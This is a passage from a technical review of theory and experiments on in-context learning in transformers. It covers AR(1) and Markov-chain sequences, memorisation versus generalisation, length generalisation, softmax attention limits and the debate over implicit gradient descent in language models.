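If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, each round multiplies the error at $w = 0.9$ by −5.7, so ten rounds multiply it by tens of millions. The same change multiplies the estimate from a single gradient step by only four. Depth therefore makes this method more accurate inside the set but much less safe outside it. Cole and colleagues use a smaller step, which leaves a wider margin, but with any fixed step the error grows once the noise is large enough.

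A layer that inverts the covariance of its own input, such as the mesa-layer, largely avoids this problem, because doubling every element of a sequence changes the least-squares estimate only slightly, through the regulariser.

Nichani and colleagues' guarantee for unfamiliar Markov chains is stronger in one respect, since it applies to weights that training has reached. But it too has a limited range, covering only chains whose probabilities meet a required minimum.

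*Towards Understanding In-Context Learning of Transformers Under Non-I.I.D. Scenarios* (Shen, Wang and Xiang) bounds the error for prompts whose examples depend on one another. The bound includes a distribution-shift term, which measures how far the examples in a prompt differ from the query in the same prompt. This term doesn't compare training data with test data, so it covers none of the four shifts above.

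### Recalling training rules or inferring new ones

The convergence theorems assume infinitely many training rules. When the training set has a finite number, as real ones do, a model can do well in two ways. It can use the context to identify which training rule generated the sequence and recall that rule from its weights, or it can infer the rule from the context alone. Only the second method works for a new rule, even one from the same distribution.

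*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines whether transformers memorise their training tasks or generalise to new ones. According to Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, the study found that the number of training tasks affects whether a transformer can solve new tasks from the same distribution, and that higher dimensions require more tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same change from memorising to generalising in all its settings, including regression and draws of coloured balls from urns.

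The most detailed evidence on order-one sequences comes from Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with perceptrons on sequences from a fixed set of $K$ randomly drawn transition tables over ten symbols, and tested them on sequences from both those tables and new ones. To identify each model's strategy, they compared its predictions with those of four Bayesian predictors. Two of the predictors are given the $K$ tables and infer which one is in use, and the other two are given only the distribution that the tables came from. In each pair, one predictor uses the frequencies of single symbols and the other uses the frequencies of symbol pairs.

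Recalling a known table has an advantage over estimating a new one because it needs less context. Picking one of 64 known tables takes at most six bits of information, while a new table of this size has 90 free numbers to estimate.

| Number of training chains | What the model learns after single-symbol frequencies | Unseen chains |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | To recall the training tables | Fails |
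| About 94 to about 7,000 | To count pairs, then to recall the training tables | Succeeds for a time, then fails |
| Above about 7,000 | To count pairs | Succeeds, apparently for good |

The lower threshold is more certain than the upper one because Gibson and colleagues observed it directly. They extrapolated the upper one from how long memorisation took to replace counting, a time that grew rapidly with $K$. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains the models had memorised, gave about 5,000.

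The lower threshold arises because pair counting and memorisation compete during training. The time a model needs to learn pair counting hardly depends on $K$, but memorising takes longer when there are more tables. Whichever circuit predicts well first receives most of the gradient, which slows the learning of the other. At $K = 94$, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on the same distribution with different random seeds. Some learned to count early, others had not done so after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. As expected if the two circuits compete, the threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the learning of the copying step, and rose tenfold when they told the model which chain it was reading, which makes memorising easier.

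The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a reduced model of the recall circuit, recall lost its advantage at a larger number of chains when the vector that identifies the chain was wider. Removing one hidden layer from the perceptron that reads this vector lowered that number by a factor of ten.

The two circuits are easy to confuse because both begin by copying the previous symbol. An induction head then looks for matches, whereas the recall circuit averages codes for all the neighbouring pairs into one summary of the sequence, and a perceptron turns that summary and the current symbol into a prediction. Gibson and colleagues tested this by inserting the summary from one chain into a sequence from another, and the model then used the first chain's transition table to predict the next symbol. Since both circuits contain a copying head, finding one does not prove that a model will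 handle new rules.

The reduced model handled new chains almost as well as optimal pair counting, without an induction head, when its summary was wide enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities and the training chains were diverse enough. Using the summary therefore does not always mean recall.

In the middle row of the table, further training lowers the training loss while the model loses its ability to handle new rules, so this failure can't be detected from the training loss alone. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) also reports temporary generalisation in the urn task, at an intermediate diversity of 32 training tasks.

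### Rules from a region that training left out

The diversity of the training rules depends on how much they differ as well as on how many there are. A model trained on a million rotations between 0 and 10 degrees may still fail on a rotation of 90 degrees, because the training rotations are all similar.

Goddard and colleagues varied the spread of the training rules, though in regression rather than AR(1) sequences. Each rule was a ten-dimensional unit vector, and the training rules came from a cap of the sphere centred on a fixed direction. They trained ten-layer transformers on caps with half-angles from 15 to 180 degrees, with 50 examples in each prompt, and tested them on narrow bands across the whole sphere.

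With caps below about 120 degrees, the models did well inside the cap and worse outside. With caps of about 120 degrees or more, they did about equally well everywhere, including on rules almost opposite to the centre of the cap. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to the answers raised the threshold to about 135 degrees. The threshold was about the same for models with two, three and ten layers.

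In ten dimensions, a cap with an angle of 120 degrees already covers about 94 per cent of the sphere's surface. But Goddard and colleagues found nearly the same threshold in three dimensions, where the cap covers 75 per cent, so the share of the surface doesn't explain the result.

The best predictor for the training distribution would not have generalised in this way, because it gives zero probability to every rule outside the cap and so can never estimate one. The transformers extrapolated because they had not fully fitted their training distribution. The models trained on narrow caps had fitted theirs more closely, and with few examples they beat least squares inside the cap. As with the Markov chains, specialising lowers the training loss but makes predictions worse for new rules.

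Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying the size of the cap and the number of rules (from 4 to 2,048). Models trained on few rules failed everywhere. With more rules, models trained on a narrow cap performed well only inside it, while those trained on a wide cap performed well across the sphere. Spreading a small number of rules over a wider cap worsened performance inside the cap, apparently because the rules were too far apart.

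Transfer also depends on what changes between training and testing. Models trained on caps of at least 45 degrees also handled rule vectors shorter than those in training. Goddard and colleagues review failures that other researchers have reported. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) found that transformers fail when the test rules are orthogonal to all the training rules. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) found that they largely fail on new kinds of function, even after training on several kinds. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) found failures when the inputs change. Goddard and colleagues suspect that the training inputs in that case varied too little.

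The regression results are probably optimistic for AR(1) sequences, because a new rule left the distribution of Goddard and colleagues' inputs unchanged.

*Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) trains a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to forecast a single dynamical system, then tests it on a different one without further training. Early in training, better performance on one system came with worse performance on the other. Any transfer is notable, because training on one system would usually encourage memorisation, but the trade-off again means that a falling training loss is a poor guide to performance on new rules.

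### Longer contexts

*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) defines length generalisation as success on sequences longer than those in training. More context should help in principle, because it contains more evidence about the rule, but a trained model may not benefit if its weights are specialised to the training lengths.

In the regression analysis of Zhang and colleagues, the error is of order $1/M + 1/N^2$, where $N$ is the length of the training prompts and $M$ is the length of the test prompt. A longer test prompt reduces only the first term. For inputs with identity covariance in $d$ dimensions, their formula gives predictions that approach the correct answer divided by $1 + (d+1)/N$ as the test prompt grows. A layer trained on prompts of 20 examples in five dimensions therefore predicts about 77 per cent of the correct answer, even when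 the test prompt contains a million examples. The layer learns in training to shrink its estimate to allow for the random variation in short prompts, and it applies the same shrinkage to long prompts, where it is unnecessary.

A second obstacle is that Sander and colleagues' layer for raw tokens uses learned positional weights, so a sequence longer than those in training would need weights that were never learned.

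The softmax copying step can also become less accurate on longer sequences. Scores that put 99.8 per cent of the attention on the right element in a sequence of 50 put only 82 per cent there at 5,000 elements and 31 per cent at 50,000. Training on short sequences does little to raise the right element's score any further.

There are few direct tests on dynamical systems. Increasing the number of observations from 30 to 50 was enough to make Tang and colleagues' transformer less accurate, but this result doesn't show which part of the model caused the failure.

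There is no general theory of when length generalisation works. Zhou and colleagues (2024) conjecture that it can occur when the task has a simple enough program in RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The paper on logit composition, which cites this conjecture, shows that a combined model works at the longer length if each of its component models does and the paper's other assumptions also hold there. It does not establish whether the component models work at that length.

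### Processes of another order

A model that counts pairs will still count pairs when the sequence follows a different kind of rule. In A A B B A A B B …, each symbol is the opposite of the one two places back, so the last two symbols determine the next. But A and B follow each symbol equally often, so pair counting gives each a probability of about one half, however long the sequence becomes.

The reverse mismatch is milder. A model that counts triples can still predict an order-one chain correctly in the long run, but it needs more data because it divides the same observations among more cases.

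*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trains a transformer on order-one and order-two chains, in sequences of 200 symbols. The paper argues that transformers prefer the simpler hypothesis when the context supports it, which here means using pair counts to predict order-one sequences. It also finds that pair-based and triple-based predictions on these sequences differ more as the context gets shorter, so the choice between them matters most when there is little data. Since both orders were part of training, the experiment tests whether a model can choose between orders it knows. A chain of order three would still be outside the training distribution.

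## How far the results describe full-size trained models

A working language model differs from the models in most of the theorems in at least six ways, and the evidence covers some of these differences much better than others:

| In most of the theorems | In a language model | Evidence on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Softmax attention | Sander and Peyré's deep constructions; a long-context limit, described next |
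| No feed-forward layers | A perceptron in every layer | Full transformers beat gradient descent in Sander and colleagues' tests; perceptrons helped to recall stored rules in Gibson and colleagues' models |
| No normalisation | Normalisation throughout | Rajaraman and colleagues' proof that it lets three layers handle Markov chains of any order |
| Elements are given vectors | Learned embeddings | Very little |
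| One family of rules | Many tasks at once | Goddard and colleagues' and Gibson and colleagues' small models, where the spread and number of training rules mattered |
| Sequences from a known rule | Text | Comparisons of in-context learning with fine-tuning, which disagree |

Normalisation can also remove information. If a model rescaled every element to length one before attention, the sequences 1, 2, 4, 8 and 8, 4, 2, 1 would both become 1, 1, 1, 1. An embedding can prevent this by mapping numbers of different sizes to vectors that point in different directions.

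### Softmax attention over a long context

Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, prove that a softmax head behaves much like a linear one when the context is long enough. Their tokens $e_t$ come from a stationary process, whose statistics stay the same along the sequence, and averages over one long sequence must approach the averages over the whole distribution. The distribution must also be elliptical, meaning a stretched version of one that looks the same in every direction, as a Gaussian is. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the tokens, the output at position $T$ approaches

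$$\gamma\, W_V\, \Sigma\, W_K^\top W_Q\, e_T ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number. Linear attention, averaged over the positions, has the same limit with $\gamma = 1$.

The 90-degree rotation shows how this works with positive weights. With augmented tokens and the query $(1, 0)$, the four scores are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the softmax weights are proportional to 2.72, 1, 0.37 and 1. The weighted average of the next elements is $(0, 0.46)$, which has the right direction and is close to the $(0, 0.5)$ that averaged linear attention gives. The softmax gives the opposite transition less weight instead of negating its output, and the next elements of the two transitions with score 0 cancel because the context is balanced.

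The long-context limit contains $\Sigma$, not its inverse. For a noisy Gaussian AR(1) sequence, $\gamma$ is constant, so a single softmax head still multiplies $W$ by the state covariance. The argument Cole and colleagues use to rule out a single linear layer therefore appears to also apply to a single softmax head in this limit, although Xu and Fang do not draw this conclusion. Letey and colleagues observed that softmax can do better at shorter context lengths.

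Xu and Fang also stack such heads to perform several gradient steps for regression. They assume that the limit holds at every position, including early ones, where a causal model has seen few examples. In their test, eight layers with fixed weights matched eight gradient steps, but the step size was only 0.01, so the eight steps cover 2 to 8 per cent of the distance to the correct regression weights. The test confirms the construction but provides no evidence about trained models or accurate regression.

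### Word embeddings and *Moby Dick*

Sander and colleagues checked whether text resembles an AR(1) process. They split *Moby Dick* into about 325,000 tokens and replaced each with its 1,280-number vector from the embedding layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They cut the book into pieces of five tokens, fitted a separate $W$ to each piece by least squares, and repeated this after shuffling the tokens of the whole book. The fit had a mean squared error above $10^{-12}$ for four times as many shuffled pieces as original ones.

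A piece of five tokens has four transitions, while $W$ has more than 1.6 million entries. Some matrix fits all four transitions exactly if their inputs are linearly independent. In practice, the fit fails when a token occurs twice with different successors. In "the ship and the whale", for example, $W$ would have to map the vector for "the" to both the vector for "ship" and the vector for "whale".

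Sander and colleagues expected shuffling to create more of these conflicts, because English rarely repeats a common word within a few words, while shuffled text can put two copies of "the" side by side. Shuffling did create more conflicts, so the check can detect order in text.

This is weak evidence for the linear rule. Random vectors in place of GPT-2's would produce almost the same conflicts, and any rule that determines the next word from the current one would fail on the same pieces. An exact fit is also weak evidence that the rule can predict the next token, because if the fifth token is new to the piece, the four transitions do not determine where $W$ sends it.

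The check also does not show that a language model estimates $W$. Sander and colleagues fitted $W$ themselves, using only GPT-2's table of word vectors and never running its attention layers.

There is little evidence on how embeddings affect in-context estimation. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* reports that a more elaborate encoding of the states made small transformers more robust on chains whose structure differed from the training chains. The encoding can therefore affect generalisation even when the rule is as simple as a transition table.

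### The dispute over gradient descent in language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that pretrained language models learn from examples in a prompt by implicit fine-tuning, in which attention turns the examples into "meta-gradients" and applies them to the original model. As evidence, they report that in-context learning and explicit fine-tuning behaved similarly in several respects on real tasks.

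The theoretical part relies on regrouping linear attention into a matrix applied to the query. A gradient step on a linear layer adds a matrix of the same form to the layer's weights. But the regrouping works for any values, so showing that a model performs gradient descent also requires showing that its values are the gradients of some loss.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, accept that there is evidence that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task. They argue that this evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do so on every well-defined task.

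The first objection is that the supporting experiments train models on the same family of tasks used to test them, while language models train on text that does not lay out such tasks explicitly. This applies to the AR(1) results too. Those models learn to predict the next element, as language models do, but every training sequence follows the same kind of rule.

The second objection is that the hand-built weights are much sparser than those of a real trained model. In the construction for regression by von Oswald and colleagues (2022), more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at the size of LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with seven billion parameters. Shen and colleagues found far fewer near-zero entries in the real model. This is weaker evidence against the construction than it seems, because a change of coordinates can turn sparse matrices into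 dense ones that perform the same computation.

They also object that the construction needs a step size proportional to $1/N$ for $N$ examples, without an explanation of how a model would find it. The softmax partly resolves this because it averages over positions automatically. Zheng and colleagues also prove that training finds the remaining constant, though in a layer designed to divide by the number of transitions.

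The third objection is that a gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more than those of models fine-tuned on the examples, even when the fine-tuning used optimisers that depend on order.

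This is strong evidence against plain batch gradient descent. Some other iterative methods remain possible, because a causal model can combine estimates made at different positions. For example, the Kaczmarz update in Sander and Peyré's linear construction depends on the order of the examples.

Shen and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on four classification datasets, using one, two, four or eight examples. They fine-tuned either all of LLaMA-7B or the value matrix of a single layer, and compared accuracy and the ten most probable output tokens. The outputs after fine-tuning differed clearly from those after prompting, and by more than the outputs of two prompts with the same examples in different orders differed from each other. Fine-tuning also needed much more data. Its accuracy on news classification rose from 42 per cent with eight examples to 69 per cent with 512.

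The comparison is a good test of the claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning, but a poorer test for an inner optimiser like the one in the AR(1) models. That optimiser fits a small matrix, which exists only in the activations, by minimising a squared error, whereas Shen and colleagues changed the permanent weights for up to 200 passes over the examples, using the language-modelling loss. They acknowledge that they could not search every part of the model where an inner optimiser might operate.

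*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) re-examined the 1.3-billion-parameter models that Dai and colleagues had used. In ordinary gradient descent, information flows back from the last layer to the earlier ones, which cannot happen in a forward pass. The paper tested a "layer-causal" version that follows the direction of the forward pass. By most of the similarity measures, this version resembled in-context learning more closely than ordinary gradient descent did on every dataset except news classification. But both versions scored low on the paper's modified measures, and the improvement may come partly from larger updates.

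The stronger claim therefore remains unproved, and the order experiments make its simplest version unlikely. These models are also small and old by current standards, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

### Matching outputs and matching computation

Matching outputs do not prove that a model uses a proposed algorithm, as the two ways of continuing 1, 2, 4, 8 showed, although a mismatch can rule the algorithm out. Accuracy is an even weaker basis for comparison, because two models can be right equally often and still disagree on individual questions.

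Changing something inside the model gives better evidence, as Gibson and colleagues did when they replaced the model's summary of one Markov chain with its summary of another. An equivalent test in a language model would involve finding an estimate of the rule in the activations, replacing it with a different one and checking that the prediction changes to match. None of the experiments in the gradient-descent dispute described above did this.

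Sensitivity measurements fall between these two kinds of evidence. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to forecast several variables at once and measured how strongly each past value influenced the predictions. These measurements identified which past values the simulated process used, often better than specialised methods. They don't show what the model calculates from those values.

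### Comparisons with linear forecasting

In forecasting benchmarks, transformers often do worse than simple linear models. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, offer an explanation based on stable autoregressive processes of order $p$. They give a linear attention layer overlapping windows of the series, each with $p + 1$ slots, and leave the last slot of the final window empty for the prediction. They prove that even with the best weights, the layer has a larger expected error than the best linear predictor. For Gaussian noise, the gap typically shrinks like $1/n$ as the context length $n$ grows.

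The comparison between attention and linear prediction is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proof fixes the coefficients of the process and then chooses the best weights for both methods. The best linear predictor has the true coefficients as its weights, so no method can beat it. The theorem therefore does not test whether attention can estimate an unknown rule from context.

An order-one process shows where the gap between the attention layer and a linear predictor comes from. If $w$ is always 0.5, a linear predictor multiplies the last element by 0.5. The attention layer has no direct path from the last element to the empty slot, so it can only multiply that element by averages of products in the context. Those averages vary from one sequence to the next, causing an error of order $1/n$. A feed-forward layer could remove the gap by writing half of the last element into the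 slot.

The result reverses when the rule varies between sequences. Suppose $w$ is 0.5 in half of the sequences and −0.5 in the others, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The best fixed linear predictor always forecasts zero and has an error of $1.33\sigma^2$. Both rules give the sequence the same variance, so one gradient step with the right step size recovers $w$ as the sequence gets longer, and its error falls to $\sigma^2$.

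Zhou and colleagues' experiments agree with their theorem. They trained layers on processes of order three, five and seven. Longer contexts reduced the error, but it stayed above that of least squares. Each added layer reduced the error by less, until it levelled off at the least-squares error. The theorem may help explain benchmarks in which both methods train on the series they later forecast, but we can infer little from it about how a pretrained model forecasts a new series.

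### Pretrained models on generated sequences

Tests on generated data suit this question because the correct rule is known. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) points out that comparisons on real data cannot explain why a model works, since nobody knows the process that produced the data.

*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models on Noisy Periodic Time Series* (2025) tested pretrained forecasting models, without further training, on generated sums of sine waves with added noise. Although these series are not AR(1), they are closely related, because without noise a sum of $k$ sine waves follows a linear rule of order $2k$, just as one coordinate of a rotation follows a rule of order two. The best pretrained models beat an unregularised linear autoregressive model when the periods were bounded and the sampling rate was high enough. They had difficulty matching it when the periods could be arbitrarily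 long, and they got worse with more sine waves, more noise or fewer samples. Of the pretrained models, Chronos models did best, followed by TimesFM.

A general procedure for fitting linear rules would probably not do worse than a linear fit in this way. The results look more like those of the small models that work well only near their training distribution, though differences in noise handling could also contribute. The paper suggests that fine-tuning on the difficult series might help.

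For sequences of symbols, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) reports that language models trained on text can learn hidden Markov models from a prompt. In a hidden Markov model, each unseen state of a Markov chain produces a visible symbol, much as the hidden state of a linear dynamical system produces measurements. The result suggests that the ability isn't confined to models trained on such sequences. Good prediction alone wouldn't show whether the language models count, filter or do something else.

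Balim and colleagues, among others, trained GPT-2-style models only on linear systems. Experiments on these models test the effect of a standard architecture, but not the effect of training on text.

### Feeding predictions back as input

To forecast several steps ahead, a model can add its prediction to the sequence and predict again. For a stable AR(1) process with $w = 0.9$, this gives $0.9\,s_T$, then $0.81\,s_T$, and so on towards zero, the mean of the process. If the noise has variance 1, the forecast's mean squared error is 1 after one step, 2.47 after three and 4.62 after ten, and it approaches 5.26, the variance of the process.

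Zhou and colleagues prove that forecasts approach the mean exponentially fast as they extend further ahead, which they call a collapse to the mean. Forecasting the mean is correct in the long run, because the current element contains less and less information about later ones. The avoidable part is the attention layer's extra error compared with the best linear predictor. Its error reaches any given level no later than the predictor's does, and usually earlier. In a 50-step test on a process of order five, both methods approached the mean and the attention layer failed first.

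They also call the procedure "chain-of-thought" and contrast it with the benefits of longer reasoning in language models. But the model only feeds back forecasts here, whereas chain-of-thought prompting lets a model write intermediate steps.

When $W$ preserves length, forecasts that shrink are wrong. The linear layer that Zheng and colleagues train on sequences with Gaussian starting vectors multiplies each coordinate of the correct answer by a fixed multiplier. Feeding predictions back in applies the multiplier again at every step, as long as they make up a small part of the context. After five steps, a multiplier of 0.8 gives about a third of the correct value, and a multiplier of 1.25 gives about three times it.

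Language models usually sample the next token from their predicted probabilities instead of feeding back an average. For an AR(1) process, the equivalent is to add fresh noise to every forecast. If the estimate of $W$ is right, the generated sequence keeps its normal variance and doesn't decay to zero.

### Does long generation become a Markov chain?

Xu and Fang claim that generation by a transformer of any depth tends towards a first-order Markov chain. They start from their long-context limit. Once the context is long enough, each attention output depends on the current token and on the covariance of the past, but no longer on individual earlier tokens. Applying this layer by layer, they show that the final activation $h_t$ approaches a fixed function $F$ of the current token:

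$$\mathbb{E}\, \| h_t - F(e_t) \|^2 \le \frac{\text{constant}}{t} .$$

If the sampling rule changes smoothly with $h_t$, then in the limit the next token depends only on the current token and fresh randomness. Xu and Fang propose this to explain why language models sometimes repeat themselves. If the chain has a state or short cycle that attracts nearby states, generation can settle there.

The model can still retain information about the rule in this limit. Once $W$ is known, an AR(1) forecast depends only on the current element. $F$ contains the covariances of the activations, which can carry information about $W$, so sequences with different rules can lead to different Markov chains.

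The results rest on strong assumptions about the activations in every layer, which must have an elliptical distribution and stationary statistics, with distant positions becoming nearly independent. The attention scores must also stay moderate, so that no head concentrates on a few tokens. Xu and Fang acknowledge that real prompts may not be stationary and that they assume the elliptical distribution without deriving it.

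Their attention scores also depend only on token contents, with no positional encoding. A head that copies the previous element by its position doesn't fit, because its output never becomes a function of the current token alone. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the copying step that builds augmented tokens, or the first half of an induction head.

The explanation of repetition has a further problem, because the theorem's assumptions exclude text that is already in a loop. A sequence stuck on one token has zero covariance, and in a sequence that repeats a cycle, distant positions never become independent. The theorem can therefore describe at most the text before the loop begins. A first-order chain also doesn't have to repeat itself, and Xu and Fang do not show that the chains of real language models have attracting states.

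The experiments test the attention limit using fixed weights and synthetic Gaussian inputs. No model generates text in any of them, so the link to repetition remains a hypothesis.
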